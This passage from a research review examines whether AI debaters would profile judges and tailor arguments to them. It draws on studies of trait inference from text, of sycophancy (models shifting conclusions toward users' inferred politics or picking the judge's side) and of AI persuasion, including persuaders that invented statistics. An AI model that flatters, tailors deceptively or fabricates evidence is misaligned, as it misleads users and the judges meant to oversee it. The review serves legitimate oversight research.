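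From a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, while Llama scored 0.62 and 0.53. These scores are modest, but conventional classifiers that the researchers trained for the task reached only about 0.61 and 0.58. A debater would not need a separate profiling tool, because the language model already has this ability.

The models also tended to be more accurate when they reported higher confidence. GPT-4o's guesses were close to chance at its lowest reported confidence and scored above 0.8 at its highest. This makes it worthwhile to combine guesses about the same person, and Lee and colleagues compared three ways of doing so. Suppose a model reads four texts by one writer and guesses Democratic for three of them, with confidence 1, 1 and 2, and Republican for the fourth, with confidence 5.

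- A majority vote ignores confidence and gives Democratic, by three to one.
- A confidence-weighted average counts each guess in proportion to its confidence. The Republican share is 5 ÷ (1 + 1 + 2 + 5) = 0.56, which is more than half, so the answer is Republican.
- The maximum-confidence method takes a majority vote among only the most confident guesses. Here that leaves one text, and the answer is again Republican.

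The maximum-confidence method did best in 10 of the 12 comparisons. GPT-4o's scores with it are below.

| What GPT-4o read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One non-political text | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| All of a person's non-political texts | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| The same, after stricter removal of political content | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| All of a person's political texts | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The first definition of "non-political" went only by the topic of the debate or forum, so a rant about taxes in a car forum counted as non-political. For the stricter test in the third row, the researchers trained a classifier to remove texts that looked political and tested the models on half of the users. The Reddit score fell from 0.80 to 0.72, which is still well above chance. The drop removed roughly a quarter of the advantage over chance, which suggests that some of the original score came from people talking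 politics in other forums.

Some topics revealed much more than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.74 from texts about religion, almost as high as from political texts, and about 0.70 from texts about science and 0.69 from texts about health. It scored lower on sports, music, fashion and movies. Scores tended to be higher for topics whose debate titles resembled political ones (correlation 0.62). This is a problem for judges of debates about assisted dying, since anything they write on the question is likely to touch on religion or health.

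Some of the words that led GPT-4o to make confident guesses were ones that Democrats used far more often, such as "Taylor Swift" in music forums and "Rivian", a maker of electric cars, in car forums. Both parties used others, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", about equally. Its guesses from these were presumably confident because it could tell what the writer was saying about them. A model may therefore still easily infer the party of a judge who avoids partisan vocabulary.

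Combining guesses requires several texts from a judge, who may not supply them. The 0.80 result on Reddit used about 21 non-political texts per person, each made of one or more comments. But the maximum-confidence method used only 2.4 of them on average, so most of the information was in a few revealing texts. A judge's question could be as revealing as those, or could contain nothing useful.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their writers had all declared a party or won approval from partisans, and the posts were in English and about American politics. The models' training data may also have included these public posts. Both models date from 2024, and stronger ones would probably do better, though no model can infer a writer's politics from text that gives no clue to them.

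### Higher scores for other traits

Privacy researchers often report much higher accuracy, but for traits that matter less here. In an influential early test, Staab and colleagues (2023) hand-labeled eight attributes for 520 real Reddit profiles and found that off-the-shelf language models could infer such information without having memorized it, according to *SPARC* (2026). Earlier programs had mostly predicted age and gender. The team didn't release the profiles because real profiles are sensitive, and later researchers built a public substitute called SynthPAI, which contains over 7,800 comments written by language models playing invented people.

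*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that got 86.7% of attributes right on that substitute. The system cites the posts behind each guess, and removing those posts hurt its accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. That fits the Reddit result, where the inferences depended mostly on a few texts. However, the eight attributes are facts such as age, occupation and income, and do not include religion or politics. People often mention their jobs in passing, but they are less likely to mention a moral outlook, which is also harder to state in a word.

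### Guessing a religion

There is little direct evidence on whether a person's religion can be inferred from text. The systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* found only eight studies that predicted religion from digital traces, and four of those used language. The others used Facebook likes, search data or phone apps.

*Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses* (2018) reports how well a simple word-counting model could infer religion from the Facebook posts of people who had each written more than 500 words. Choosing among five religious labels, the model was right 54.1% of the time, against 48.8% for always naming the most common label. With only Christian and non-religious to choose from, its accuracy was 78.0%, against 72.8% for always answering "Christian". The same method distinguished liberals from conservatives with 76.4% accuracy, 12.1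 points above its baseline, so religion was harder to infer than politics.

This may be partly because ordinary religious cues are faint. *Christians and Buddhists Are Comparably Happy on Twitter* found that Christians used more words about family than Buddhists did, by 0.4 standard deviations. If usage follows a bell curve, about 66% of Christians write about family more than the average Buddhist does. A debater can use this cue in combination with others, but it is nearly useless in a two-sentence question.

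A recent test with current models is more worrying, though it used messages written by AI assistants. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) invented users whose stored records pointed to one of ten private traits, including Judaism and Islam. Assistants then answered routine messages for these users, such as a request for hotel preferences. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read only the reply and guessed the user's private trait without a list to choose from. When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol never named a trait in its replies, but Luna's first guess was still right in 21% of cases, after subtracting how often it named the trait when the records were missing.

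The clues to religion included being back before sundown on Friday, avoiding pork in shared dishes, and wanting a quiet space for prayer. A debater that only has to choose between "religious" and "secular" has an easier task than one that must name a trait without being given options. But the 21% is an average over all ten traits, most of them medical, and it counts a case as a leak if any one of five replies revealed the trait. The judge of a debate on assisted dying also has little reason to mention food.

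Researchers therefore have an old result from weak methods and a new one from artificial messages, but no good measurement of how well a current model can guess a real judge's religion from a short text on a moral question.

### Guessing a moral outlook

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, sorts people's moral concerns into five categories: care for the vulnerable, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity or purity. Researchers can measure a person's moral outlook with the standard questionnaire, which has six items for each category and produces five scores between 6 and 36.

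People's scores on the five moral foundations are correlated. Among 1,282 Norwegians whose answers appear in *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and loyalty, authority and purity correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two groups were only 0.08 to 0.37. A debater that detects a judge's respect for authority can therefore guess that the judge also cares about purity. Knowing a judge's politics also helps a debater guess these scores. In research reviewed in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), liberals gave more weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weighed all five more equally.

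People's language reveals some of their moral concerns more clearly than others. Kennedy and colleagues (2021) found this in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* by matching 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people with the writers' questionnaire answers.

The moral concern that people mention most may not reveal the most about them. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* estimates that only 2.2% of some 112,000 Facebook posts contained moral language, and fairness accounted for 47.5% of those, more than any other moral foundation. If nearly everyone appeals to fairness, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a debater learns little from a mention of it. Purity came up much less often, and if the people who mention it are mostly those who care about it, a debater would learn more from a single mention. Purity is probably also the foundation closest to arguments about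 the sanctity of life, so such a cue would be especially useful in a debate on assisted dying.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) also tried to predict moral values from people's writing, using conventional classifiers. The average F1 was 0.64, against 0.52 for random guessing, and it fell to 0.58 after a language model had polished the texts. A current language model might do better than these classifiers. Facebook is also a pessimistic guide because little of the writing there is about morality, whereas a judge explaining a verdict on assisted dying writes about morality throughout.

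### From a label to a winning argument

A debater with modest average accuracy can still benefit from tailoring if it tailors only when it is confident. In the running example, a debater that is right about 57% of judges, and equally unsure of each, should never tailor, because the compassion or autonomy appeal would win only 58.5% of the time and safeguards win 60%. Now suppose the debater is 85% sure about one judge in five and can only guess about the others. It is still right about 57% of judges overall, but it can use a tailored appeal on the one in five, winning 72.5% of those debates, and argue safeguards to everyone else. Its overall win rate rises to 62.5%, the same as if it were 65% sure about every judge. GPT-4o's reported confidence separated good guesses from bad ones well enough to make this strategy realistic.

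Inferring a judge's views from text can fail because models are sometimes confident without reason. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) asked a chatbot to infer users' political views from their conversations and had the users rate the guesses. In one sample reply, the chatbot took a user's care over data and evidence as a sign of a "practical, centrist mindset". In another, it declined to guess because the user had not mentioned any political topic. Research on sycophancy addresses whether models change their answers after making such a guess.

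The labels are also much coarser than the outlooks they stand for. The 2018 Facebook model's accuracy fell from 76% to 34% when it had to choose among twelve political identities instead of two, though always guessing the most common identity would have scored only 21%. The finer distinctions matter in a debate about assisted dying. A libertarian and a religious traditionalist may both vote Republican, but an appeal to autonomy that persuades the libertarian could easily put off the traditionalist.

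Forum users also differ from judges. They chose to write, often at length, and Lee and colleagues selected people with a clear party. A pool of judges would include many who are undecided or hold mixed views, and whose writing gives mixed signals. Those judges are probably the hardest to classify, but a well-chosen argument may be more likely to sway them than committed partisans, who are easy to identify but may have already made up their minds.

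Even with a correct and detailed label for the judge, a debater may not know what to say. The 2018 Facebook study considered this problem in the case of Cambridge Analytica, a firm notorious for building psychological profiles of voters. Interest in militarism was one of the easier traits to predict, but the two words that best predicted it were "xbox" and "man", and any advertiser could already target male gamers directly. The study expressed doubt that such profiles added much to a campaign. In the assisted-dying debate, a debater might correctly infer that the judge is Catholic without knowing whether the judge agrees with the Church on this question, has watched a parent die in pain, or resents appeals to faith from a machine.

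## What sycophancy toward users predicts about debaters

A debater's guess about a judge matters only if the debater acts on it. Few experiments have tested whether debaters do, but researchers have studied for several years whether chatbots tailor their answers to users. A model that gives more conservative answers to users it knows are conservative might, as a debater, give more conservative reasons to a conservative judge.

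In simple early tests of sycophancy, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models prompts in which the user stated a view, and the models often chose the answer that matched it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five released assistants on more ordinary tasks. In the task closest to debate, the user asked for comments on an argument and sometimes added that they really liked or disliked it. The comments on the same argument became warmer or harsher to match. The assistants also backed down easily. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

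Sharma and colleagues suspected that people teach models sycophancy by rewarding it when they rate responses. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, such as truthfulness, then fitted a statistical model to predict which response in each pair a person had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chances of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people rewarded truthfulness too.

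Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also found a weak preference for agreeable responses. In one dataset, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In two others, the gaps were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gap was often largest where the user was right, so people had good reason to prefer agreement there.

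An assistant therefore learns to please users from a weak signal mixed with many others, whereas a debater trained on verdicts is rewarded only for winning over the judge.

### The judge in the user's place

In the analogy between assistants and debaters, the judge takes the user's place, the verdict replaces the user's approval, and cues about the judge replace whatever the user has inadvertently revealed. The main difference is what each system is free to change.

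| System | What it can change | Sycophancy on assisted dying |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Its conclusion and its reasons | Advises a religious user against legalizing it and a secular user in favor |
| Debater with an assigned side | Its reasons, emphasis and omissions | Argues for legalizing it to both judges, from compassion to one and from autonomy to the other |
| Debater that picks its side | Its conclusion, before the debate starts, and its reasons throughout | Argues against legalizing it to the religious judge and for it to the secular one |

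Most debate experiments assign the sides. In their 2026 debates, Carro and colleagues instructed each debater, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement." In the 2018 protocol, each debater states its own answer, so it can pick the one the judge will like. Experiments in which assistants change their conclusions are therefore evidence mainly about debaters that pick a side. For debaters with assigned sides, the useful experiments are those in which an assistant reaches the same conclusion but supports it differently.

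### Which cues change an assistant's conclusion

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated two things a model might react to: what users say they think, and what kind of people they are. They used a language model to write 450 political dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with a short factual news item containing evidence for both sides. Then they asked 13 models for an opinion on each item under four conditions:

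- with no information about the user;
- with a label and short profile of the user, drawn from nine political types that the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, uses to describe Americans;
- with a first-person statement in which the user took the left-leaning or right-leaning side but revealed nothing about who they were;
- with both the label and the statement.

A panel of three language models scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers compared each score with the same model's score when it knew nothing about the user.

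The label alone shifted all 13 models toward the politics associated with it. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 shifted most, by as much as 9 points to the right and 7 to the left, while Mistral-Small-3.2-24B stayed within a 4-point range. The user had expressed no opinion in this condition, so the models had to predict what such a person would think and move toward that view. A debater would have to do the same with a judge who mentions a faith or a party but says nothing about assisted dying.

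Stated opinions had a different pattern of effects. Fu and colleagues measured the gap between each model's average shift toward a right-leaning user and its average shift toward a left-leaning one. For stated opinions, the gap was 10.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B and only 1.1 for Qwen3-32B. Kimi-K2.5 had a gap of −5.2, meaning it moved away from the user's opinion.

The models that responded most to labels tended to respond least to opinions. Across the 13 models, the Spearman correlation between the two kinds of susceptibility was −0.76, where −1 means that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. Kimi-K2.5 would have seemed fairly robust if tested only for deference to stated opinions, but its gap for labels was 15.8 points. The sample is small, and Fu and colleagues warn against relying on the exact order. Still, the result makes it hard to describe a model's sycophancy in general,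 and harder to predict from one score how the model would treat a judge.

When a model had both the label and the statement, the shift was close to the larger of the two single effects rather than their sum. Sometimes the label outweighed the statement. When a user labeled as a "Committed Conservative" argued for the left-leaning side, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. A debater with this habit would argue from Church teaching to a Catholic judge who had just disagreed with the Church. That argument would probably lose, so training on verdicts might correct the habit. The sizes of the shifts are less certain in this condition because the three scoring models agreed less with one another, and their scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings in a check of 100 of these answers.

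Judges can also reveal their politics through word choice. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They asked each question in two versions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The models' answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the wording suggested.

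Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs among the seven open-weight models and 4.2% among the three closed models. The closed models varied widely, though. With multiple-choice answers, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed in at most 0.9%. The topics did not include assisted dying, which also has loaded terms. A judge who writes "assisted suicide" probably gives a debater more information for tailoring its arguments than one who writes "assisted dying".

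The assumptions in a question affected the answers more than its terms did. For example, when a question about immigration began with pressure on public services rather than contributions to economic growth, the answers tended to reflect that assumption. The average difference was 1.14 points. This partly measures agreement with the assumptions, since the opposing versions were separate statements rather than one sentence with a few words changed.

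Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also placed short biographies of the user before neutral survey questions. The 2,700 biographies varied the user's political ideology, race, gender, age and education. In the eight models with enough usable answers, stated ideology had the largest effect. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The other traits had small and inconsistent effects, although the researchers had predicted otherwise before collecting the data. Partial eta squared, a standard measure of how much variation a factor accounts for, was between 0.10 and 0.37 for ideology and no higher than 0.02 for any other trait.

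This fits the results of Fu and colleagues, whose labels described political types and not just demographic groups. But it leaves two explanations open. The models may infer little about politics from a person's age or race, or they may infer it and not act on it. A debater has more reason than an assistant to act on such weak cues, since they add up. An assistant can also decline to answer, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did on the first attempt for 17.9% of the biography prompts, whereas a debater that refused to defend its side would lose.

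A model's answer may not be neutral even when the model is told nothing about the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that a model's answers to researchers' political survey questions partly reflect who the model assumes is asking. They found that models became less liberal when the prompt identified the user as conservative. If they are right, a debater that knows nothing about its judge may still argue to an imagined one, perhaps someone like the people who usually run such tests. These effects may be stronger in conversation. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites work in which arguing over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

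Some of these shifts may be reasonable, since a user's opinion can contain a good argument. To account for this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and noted whether the claim in each message deserved agreement. They counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the models were reacting to the profile's content and its fit with the message. The effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. It may also weaken in a long debate, where a cue from the judge's opening question could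 be many pages back by the final round.

### Same conclusion, different reasons

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, by Shomik Jain and colleagues, distinguishes agreement sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) from perspective sycophancy (excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint). A model can mirror a conservative reader's viewpoint by describing a news story from a conservative angle, without telling the reader that they are right. A debater assigned a side that the judge opposes can't simply agree with the judge, but it can adopt the judge's perspective.

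The researchers had 38 American students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, collecting an average of 90 questions per student. To measure agreement, they gave five models ten personal conflicts from Reddit in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted how often each model failed to suggest that the writer was at fault. With a summary of the student's past conversations in the prompt, this rate rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. It did not rise significantly for GPT-5.1. Three models also became 5 to 15 points more agreeable after machine-written conversations that contained nothing about the student. Agreement can therefore increase even when a model has no information about the judge.

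The results for perspective were different. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained possible US government policies on topics such as abortion and taxes, with and without the student's conversation history. The students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own politics on a four-point scale. The history made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model had guessed the student's politics correctly, as judged by the student. Ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher when the guess was very accurate than when the model couldn't make one.

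This is some of the best evidence that models first make inferences about a user and then tailor their answers, because the conversations were real and the users did the rating themselves. But the prompt let each model choose which policy to explain. A model that picked border enforcement for one student and work visas for another had changed its subject as well as its framing. A debater with an assigned side can't choose its subject this way.

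A smaller experiment illustrates the same conclusion more clearly. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up ChatGPT accounts with views typical of Republican or Democratic voters on gun rights, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination. They stored these views either in ChatGPT's memory, which saves details from earlier conversations, or in its custom instructions, where users describe themselves. They never named a party. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects.

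When asked for three things that would improve America, ChatGPT recommended better education to both accounts that used memory. It recommended teaching national history, values and civics to the Republican-leaning account, as a way to unite a divided country. To the Democratic-leaning account, it presented education as necessary for a working democracy, a competitive economy and social mobility. If the two account holders were judges in a debate on school funding, a debater could win over both by giving each different reasons for the same position.

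Elsewhere the recommendations themselves differed. With custom instructions, the Republican-leaning account was advised to finish border barriers, and the Democratic-leaning one to invest in clean energy. Answers about the effects of climate change hardly differed.

The experiment used GPT-4o, an older model. It mostly compared single answers, so some of the contrasts may be due to chance. When the researchers asked for news stories on two days, the same account received mostly different stories. They did not repeat the question about America, so it is unclear how much of the difference in reasons came from the accounts' politics.

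Fu and colleagues' results on omissions are based on far more answers. Their scoring models marked an answer for selection bias if it presented one side's facts and left out the other's, and for structural bias if it ignored trade-offs and treated one position as the only defensible one.

| What the model knew about the user | Selection bias | Structural bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
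| Label only | 20% | 30% |
| Stated opinion only | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

A label alone raised both kinds of bias about 60% as much as a stated opinion did. Fu and colleagues conclude that identity-driven sycophancy is harder to detect, because the answer leans toward the user while looking fairly balanced. The prompt's instruction not to mention the user's identity may have contributed to this.

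A developer can't apply these signs of bias directly to debaters, because an advocate is supposed to present one side. A debater's omissions suggest tailoring only if they change with the judge.

Fu and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to assigning a debater a side. They told five of the models to play a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character, partly to see whether a firm character would protect against sycophancy. The character strongly affected where each model started on the left–right scale, but it accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's label or opinion then moved the model. Another proposed defense, self-blinding, hides the cue from the model while it answers.

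Assigning a model a position therefore didn't stop it from shifting toward the user's views. A debater might likewise shift toward the judge's views within the limits of its side. The comparison is loose, though, because the character had no rule against conceding and no opponent to exploit a concession.

Engineers have also built tailoring into a system on purpose. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a generator that plans its arguments around an estimate of what the audience believes. A language model played a skeptic who held the opposite view and scored how far each argument moved it. The system beat the rival methods, most clearly on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain their opinions in detail and invite others to argue. Results from a simulated skeptic are weak evidence about people, but they suggest that a model can turn a description of someone's beliefs into arguments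 for the opposite side, which an assigned debater needs to do when facing an unsympathetic judge.

### Debaters that pick the judge's side

The closest thing to a direct test is a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues. They tested GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 145 moral and contested questions, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. They started with 300 questions and dropped any on which a model changed its stance when they reworded the question.

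Next, the researchers wrote descriptions of judges who would probably disagree with the model. In one example, the model valued doing one's duty above punishing a wrongdoer, so the judge was a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. The researchers told the model that its goal was to convince the judge, described the judge, and asked which side it would defend. As a control, they asked the same question without any description.

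The models often switched to the judge's side when they had a description of the judge, but rarely changed sides without one. The difference was statistically significant in both settings (p < 0.0001).

Facing an opponent did not reliably discourage switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy than in debate, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

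However, the actual judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be analytical and objective. The debaters switched sides because they expected the biased judge described to them, and the experiment can't show whether switching would have persuaded such a judge.

Switching probably hurt the models with the judge they actually had, Claude 3.5 Haiku, since they had an advantage when arguing for their own views in both debate and consultancy. But Haiku seems to have had opinions too. When it judged the same question repeatedly with different debaters, it chose the same side about 85% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. If its opinions resembled the debaters' own, any model that switched was arguing against what the judge already believed. A judge who really was vindictive might have rewarded the switch.

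It is also unclear whether this counts as sycophancy. The prompt told the models to win, and a lawyer who could pick either side would also think about the judge. Nothing suggests that the models changed their minds about the question, and they had rarely changed sides when they knew nothing about the judge. This looks more like a deliberate tactic than a habit of deference. That makes it more relevant to debaters, since training on verdicts would reward the tactic whether or not the model wanted to please.

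Carro and colleagues did not test irrelevant descriptions of the judge, such as one saying the judge enjoys gardening. That control would help because Jain and colleagues found that irrelevant machine-written conversations made some models more agreeable. However, the mismatched profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested had little effect.

The prompts in the 2025 experiment also described the judge to the debater that received the leftover side, so the transcripts contain arguments by debaters that knew about the judge but could not choose their conclusion. When the researchers removed the description, they asked only which side the model would pick and did not run the debate. Without matching arguments from debaters that knew nothing about the judge, the transcripts can't show how much the description changed the reasons debaters gave.

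### Where the analogy could fail

How readily a model agrees with users doesn't necessarily predict how much it will tailor arguments as a debater. Suppose a debater has to argue for assisted dying before a judge who thinks it is murder. A sycophantic assistant would soften its position or give it up. A debater that did this would lose, so training on verdicts would make such concessions rarer. The same training could also teach it to argue from the judge's belief in the value of life. The trained debater would then look less sycophantic on the usual tests while tailoring its arguments more.

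For the same reason, low sycophancy scores are not very reassuring. Some of the more capable assistants barely react to users. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest shift of the 14 models Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, and GPT-5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable when it had a student's history. But developers have good reason to train assistants against flattery, especially after OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Such training may suppress the behavior without removing the ability to read a user, and rewarding a debater only for winning would encourage it to use that ability again.

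A good test would assign a debater its side, describe the judge as religious in some runs and secular in others, and record which reasons the debater gives. It would also repeat the runs with the same judge, to measure how much the reasons vary by chance. Each of these results would count against the analogy:

- The reasons differ no more between the religious and the secular judge than between two runs with the same judge. In that case, models bend toward users but not toward judges.
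- The tone changes and the reasons do not. The debater would then be adapting its manner, which is mostly harmless.
- The models that defer most as assistants are not the ones that tailor most as debaters. Sycophancy tests would then be no help in choosing a debater.
- Training on verdicts makes the reasons more alike across judges. That could happen if the best general argument beats the tailored ones with nearly everyone, or if opponents learn to expose tailoring.

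For a debater that picks its side, the analogy would fail if irrelevant facts about the judge caused as much switching as relevant ones.

Debaters likely tailor their reasons to the judge at least somewhat, since a political label alone shifted every model that Fu and colleagues tested. Sycophancy scores are much less likely to show which debaters tailor most. Among the same 13 assistants, those more susceptible to labels tended to be less susceptible to opinions, and arguing for an assigned side differs from both more than they differ from each other. Assistants can't show whether training makes debaters' reasons more alike, because they have no opponent and nobody trains them to win.

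## Whether tailored arguments persuade better

Tailoring arguments to a judge helps a debater only if the judge then sides with it more often. In the running example, tailoring raises the win rate from 60% to 80%, but those numbers are invented. Persuasion trials with tens of thousands of people suggest that the real gain is usually much smaller, mainly because a good general argument is hard to beat. Most of these trials pair one AI persuader with one person, with no opposing debater and no verdict, so their results need some adjustment before they can be applied to debate.

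### A large trial with a small gain

The biggest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them toward a fixed stance on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

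The team gave the models personal information in three ways:

- They put the person's opening rating, and the person's written explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
- They trained models further on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with that information plus facts such as age, gender, ideology and party.
- They trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will move someone, and let it use the personal data to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies.

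Personalization added an average of 0.43 points across all three (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method in any of the studies added more than 1 point. According to a later manuscript of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, the effect without personalization was 8.5 points, so personal data made the models about 5% more persuasive.

Other changes had much larger effects. A plain prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. A prompt that told it to present plenty of facts and evidence beat the plain one by 2.29 points. The prompt for moral reframing, which means aligning the case with the audience's core moral values, did significantly worse than the plain one. This result counts against the worry about tailoring, since moral reframing was the technique in the trial most similar to appealing to the judge's faith.

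Persuasion rose by about 0.30 points for each additional checkable claim the model made, but many of those claims were false. Only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. A persuasive untailored argument is therefore not necessarily honest. In the assisted-dying debate, for example, a debater might give every judge a long list of statistics about safeguards, some of them wrong.

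The 0.43 measures the benefit of adding personal data to a conversation, since the models without the data still talked with the person and could see and answer objections. Personal data might help a debater more if the judge never speaks, because the debater can't learn from the judge's replies. But the data here included people's own explanations of their views, which is better information than most debaters could infer from a judge's question.

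### Smaller trials with larger effects

People usually cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) for the opposite conclusion. In that study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

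The odds that participants ended up in greater agreement with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a person without it. That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Even without the information, GPT-4 had 21.9% higher odds than people, although that difference could easily be chance. The relevant comparison for tailoring is between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it.

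The original article called that difference significant. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues report a calculation error. By the corrected estimate, personal data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07). They now say this comparison can't establish that personalization helped.

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) used fuller profiles that included personality scores. Each of its 33 participants went through six formats, four of them debates with GPT-4o-mini. The most persuasive format moved people toward the AI's side 51% of the time, against 32% for a fixed text written by a person. That debate format, however, used one AI agent to advise on how to suit the argument to the participant and another to supply statistics, which it was allowed to invent. One example in the paper combines the observation that the participant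 is a teacher with a made-up survey figure of 62%. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of tailoring, fabrication and live debate, and the difference amounts to about six people.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested donation appeals tailored to 24 groups of Americans, defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant read short posts from cancer charities, some written for their own group, some generic, and some written for a group with the opposite traits. Participants could then give away part of a ten-cent bonus. Personalized posts increased donations over generic ones in one experiment (642 people) but not in the other (658 people), where posts written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones.

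The penalty for a mismatch supports premise 1, that a listener's values affect which appeals work, but not premise 3, that a matched appeal beats a good general one. A speaker who avoids offending anyone may get most of the benefit without knowing anything about the listener. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) also bears on premise 1, though the association may only mean that people with similar values find each other easier to persuade. The same paper cites earlier work in which people rarely tried moral reframing even for a cash prize, either because it didn't occur to them or because they didn't know how. Language models can do moral reframing, so their poor results with it are stronger evidence against the technique.

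The largest effect comes from the smallest trial, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot shifted people toward its position in 53% of conversations when it had these signals and 26% when it didn't. When it had the signals, it was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt to it, and it asked fewer questions, so the signals themselves may not explain the gain. A debater that only exchanges text with a judge wouldn't have these signals.

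| Trial | What the persuader knew | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinion, reasons and, in some studies, demographics | The same models without the data | 0.43 points more on a 100-point scale |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without the data | Odds 48.7% higher, not significant |
| Timm and colleagues | Demographics and personality, plus invented statistics | A fixed human text | 51% moved, against 32% |
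| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic appeals | A gain in one experiment of two |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | The same chatbot without them | 53% moved, against 26% |

Pooling earlier trials doesn't settle whether tailored arguments persuade better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Only one of the estimates involved personalization, and it came from the Salvi experiment.

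### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when the results are put in the same units. A standard formula converts an odds ratio to a difference in standard deviations by multiplying its natural logarithm by √3/π, or about 0.55. The corrected 48.7% increase in the odds then becomes 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.45. If ratings in the British trial had a standard deviation of 28 points, which is an assumption, its effect of 0.43 points is 0.015 standard deviations. That is far smaller but lies inside the interval, so the Salvi experiment can't rule out an effect as small as the British one.

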